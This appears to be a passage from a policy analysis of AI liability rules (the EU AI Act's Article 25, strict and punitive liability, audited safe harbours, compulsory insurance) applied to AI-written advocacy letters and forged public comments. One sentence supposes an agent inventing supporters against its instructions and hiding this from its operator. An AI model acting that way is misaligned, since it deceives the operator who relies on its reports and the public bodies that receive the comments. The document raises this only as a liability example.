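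Article 25 deals with high-risk systems. Another company takes over the provider's duties if it does one of three things:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the result is still high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but must cooperate and supply the information and technical access that the new provider needs. It does not have to hand over documentation if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

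The list of high-risk uses includes influencing the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. Suppose a city government supplies a general writing assistant, and a platform adapts it to persuade residents before a referendum on gas heaters. Under Article 25, the platform could become the provider of a high-risk system and have to manage its risks, keep technical records and arrange human oversight. If the platform instead sent the same arguments to a board about to vote on a heater rule, Article 25 would ordinarily not apply, because the board's vote is neither an election nor a referendum.

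Reed and colleagues note that the AI Act uses "deployer" for the organisation that uses a system, while they use it for a company that adapts a model for others. Under the Act's definition, the consultant who orders letters is usually the deployer.

Anyone who becomes a provider under the AI Act can be fined for breaching a provider's duties, but a victim who wants compensation must rely on other law. The withdrawn directive would have let some breaches of the Act support a claim for damages.

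### Strict liability and punitive damages

Strict liability would make developers pay regardless of fault. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), republished from The Conversation, argues that this would shift risk from society to the companies seeking large revenues from AI. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, gave senators a more specific reason for it, warning in a statement that existing law will do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse. A forger with few assets may ignore a large judgment that the developer can pay.

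Suppose a developer is strictly liable for the $2 million loss from a fraudulent campaign, faces a 10% chance of a successful claim, and cannot recover anything from the other parties. Its expected cost is $200,000 per fraudulent campaign. If one campaign in 1,000 is fraudulent and the developer cannot tell which, it would have to charge about $200 extra for every campaign. The price of the text would rise from $60 to $260, which a client paying $300,000 would hardly notice.

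Strict liability therefore would not necessarily end AI-assisted advocacy. The idea's main weakness is that honest campaigns would pay the same $200 as dishonest ones, and the surcharge would give platforms no reason to check consent unless the developer offered a discount for doing so. Forgers could also avoid it by using an open-weight model.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil developed the best-known version of strict liability for AI. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues that ordinary damages cannot deter the risk of disasters too large for any company or insurer to pay for, because afterward there may be nobody left to sue or no money to collect. He would therefore add punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger.

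As a simplified example, suppose a flaw creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $1 billion. If the same flaw is likely to cause 100 smaller accidents for which victims can sue, a court could add $10 million to the damages in each. The developer would pay for the expected loss before any disaster happened.

Critics reply that juries cannot reliably estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster. A small error in that estimate would change the award by millions. Courts also limit punitive damages, which normally require blameworthy conduct and must bear some relation to the actual harm.

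The extra damages would seldom apply to fabricated comments, because a model writing a letter on request is little evidence that it could cause a catastrophe. They would be more likely to apply if an agent invented supporters against its instructions and then hid this from its operator, because the same behaviour could be dangerous in an agent with more power.

### A safe harbour for audited firms

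A more lenient approach would keep negligence as the test but protect companies that pass an independent audit. California's SB 813, which stalled in 2025, would have let private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. It would not have changed a claim over a forged letter, which usually involves neither.

Legislators could write a similar rule for advocacy platforms. An auditor would check that the software prompts people to confirm their letters, keeps the consent records and lets clients contact a sample of senders. A platform that passed would have a defence if a customer deceived it. The best argument for such a rule is that a small firm would know what to do before it sent anything. Auditing consent is also far easier than judging whether a general model is safe.

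The certificate could protect a platform even after its conduct had changed, for example if it passed an audit in January and switched off the confirmation step in June. Even an audit of each campaign can miss a small fraud. If 1% of 20,000 letters are forged, an auditor who checks 50 at random has about a 60% chance of finding no forgeries. A safe harbour would therefore have to end when the platform received good evidence of forgery, regardless of its certificate.

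### Compulsory insurance

Weil and other scholars have also proposed making AI companies carry liability insurance, as most places require of drivers. The insurance would help victims when a platform cannot pay them, and an insurer that expects to pay claims has a reason to inspect the companies it covers.

However, premiums reflect expected payouts, so they might be too low to persuade a platform to check consent if victims can seldom enforce the liability rule. Suppose one campaign in 20 is fraudulent, each fraudulent one causes a $2 million loss, and victims have a 10% chance of a successful claim. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, a fair premium is $10,000 per campaign. Consent checks that prevent 90% of the harm would lower it to $1,000. If the checks cost $20,000 per campaign, the platform would skip them because it would save only $9,000. The saving would cover the cost only if the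 chance of a successful claim were above about 22%.

A larger objection is that insurance would not cover deliberate forgery. A bond could, but one large enough to matter might drive small platforms out of business. Insurers also have few past AI claims on which to base prices.

### The proposals compared

Most of the proposals that provide for damages require the claimant to have suffered a recognised loss. SB 813 required personal injury or property damage. The AI LEAD Act and Blackburn's draft also accept financial, reputational or emotional harm. None of them would compensate the public for a board receiving comments from people who did not exist.

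| Proposal | Model developer | Platform | Consultant | Client | Harm it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act and Blackburn's draft | Liable for careless or defective design | Liable for its own software and for intentional misuse of the model | Liable if it intentionally misuses the system | Only if it uses the system | Physical, financial, reputational or emotional |
| RISE Act | Immune for some errors if a licensed professional uses its AI | May share the immunity | No new liability | No new liability | Creates no claim |
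| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | Loses immunity | Loses immunity when its conduct involves generative AI | Little change | Little change | Creates no claim |
| CLAIM Act draft | Easier to sue over its agents | Not the main target | Not the main target | Not the main target | Harm to third parties from agents |
| White House framework | Protected from state penalties for customers' conduct | General fraud laws remain | General fraud laws remain | General fraud laws remain | Creates no claim |
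| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Safety duties for the largest developers | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Catastrophic risks |
| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Easier to prove causation | Easier to prove causation | Easier to prove causation if it uses the AI | Only if it uses the AI | Whatever national law recognises |
| Article 25 of the AI Act | Must help the new provider | Takes on the provider's duties for high-risk uses | Only if it changes or rebrands the system | Only if it changes or rebrands the system | No loss needed, but ordinary comments are not high-risk |
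| Weil's strict liability | Liable without fault | Depends on the version | Existing law | Existing law | A compensable loss, with more for signs of catastrophic risk |
| Safe harbour for audited firms | Protected if certified | Protected if the scheme covers platforms | Existing law | Existing law | SB 813: personal injury or property damage |
| Compulsory insurance | Must insure | Must insure if the scheme covers platforms | Existing law | Existing law | Losses for which the insured is liable, but not deliberate fraud |
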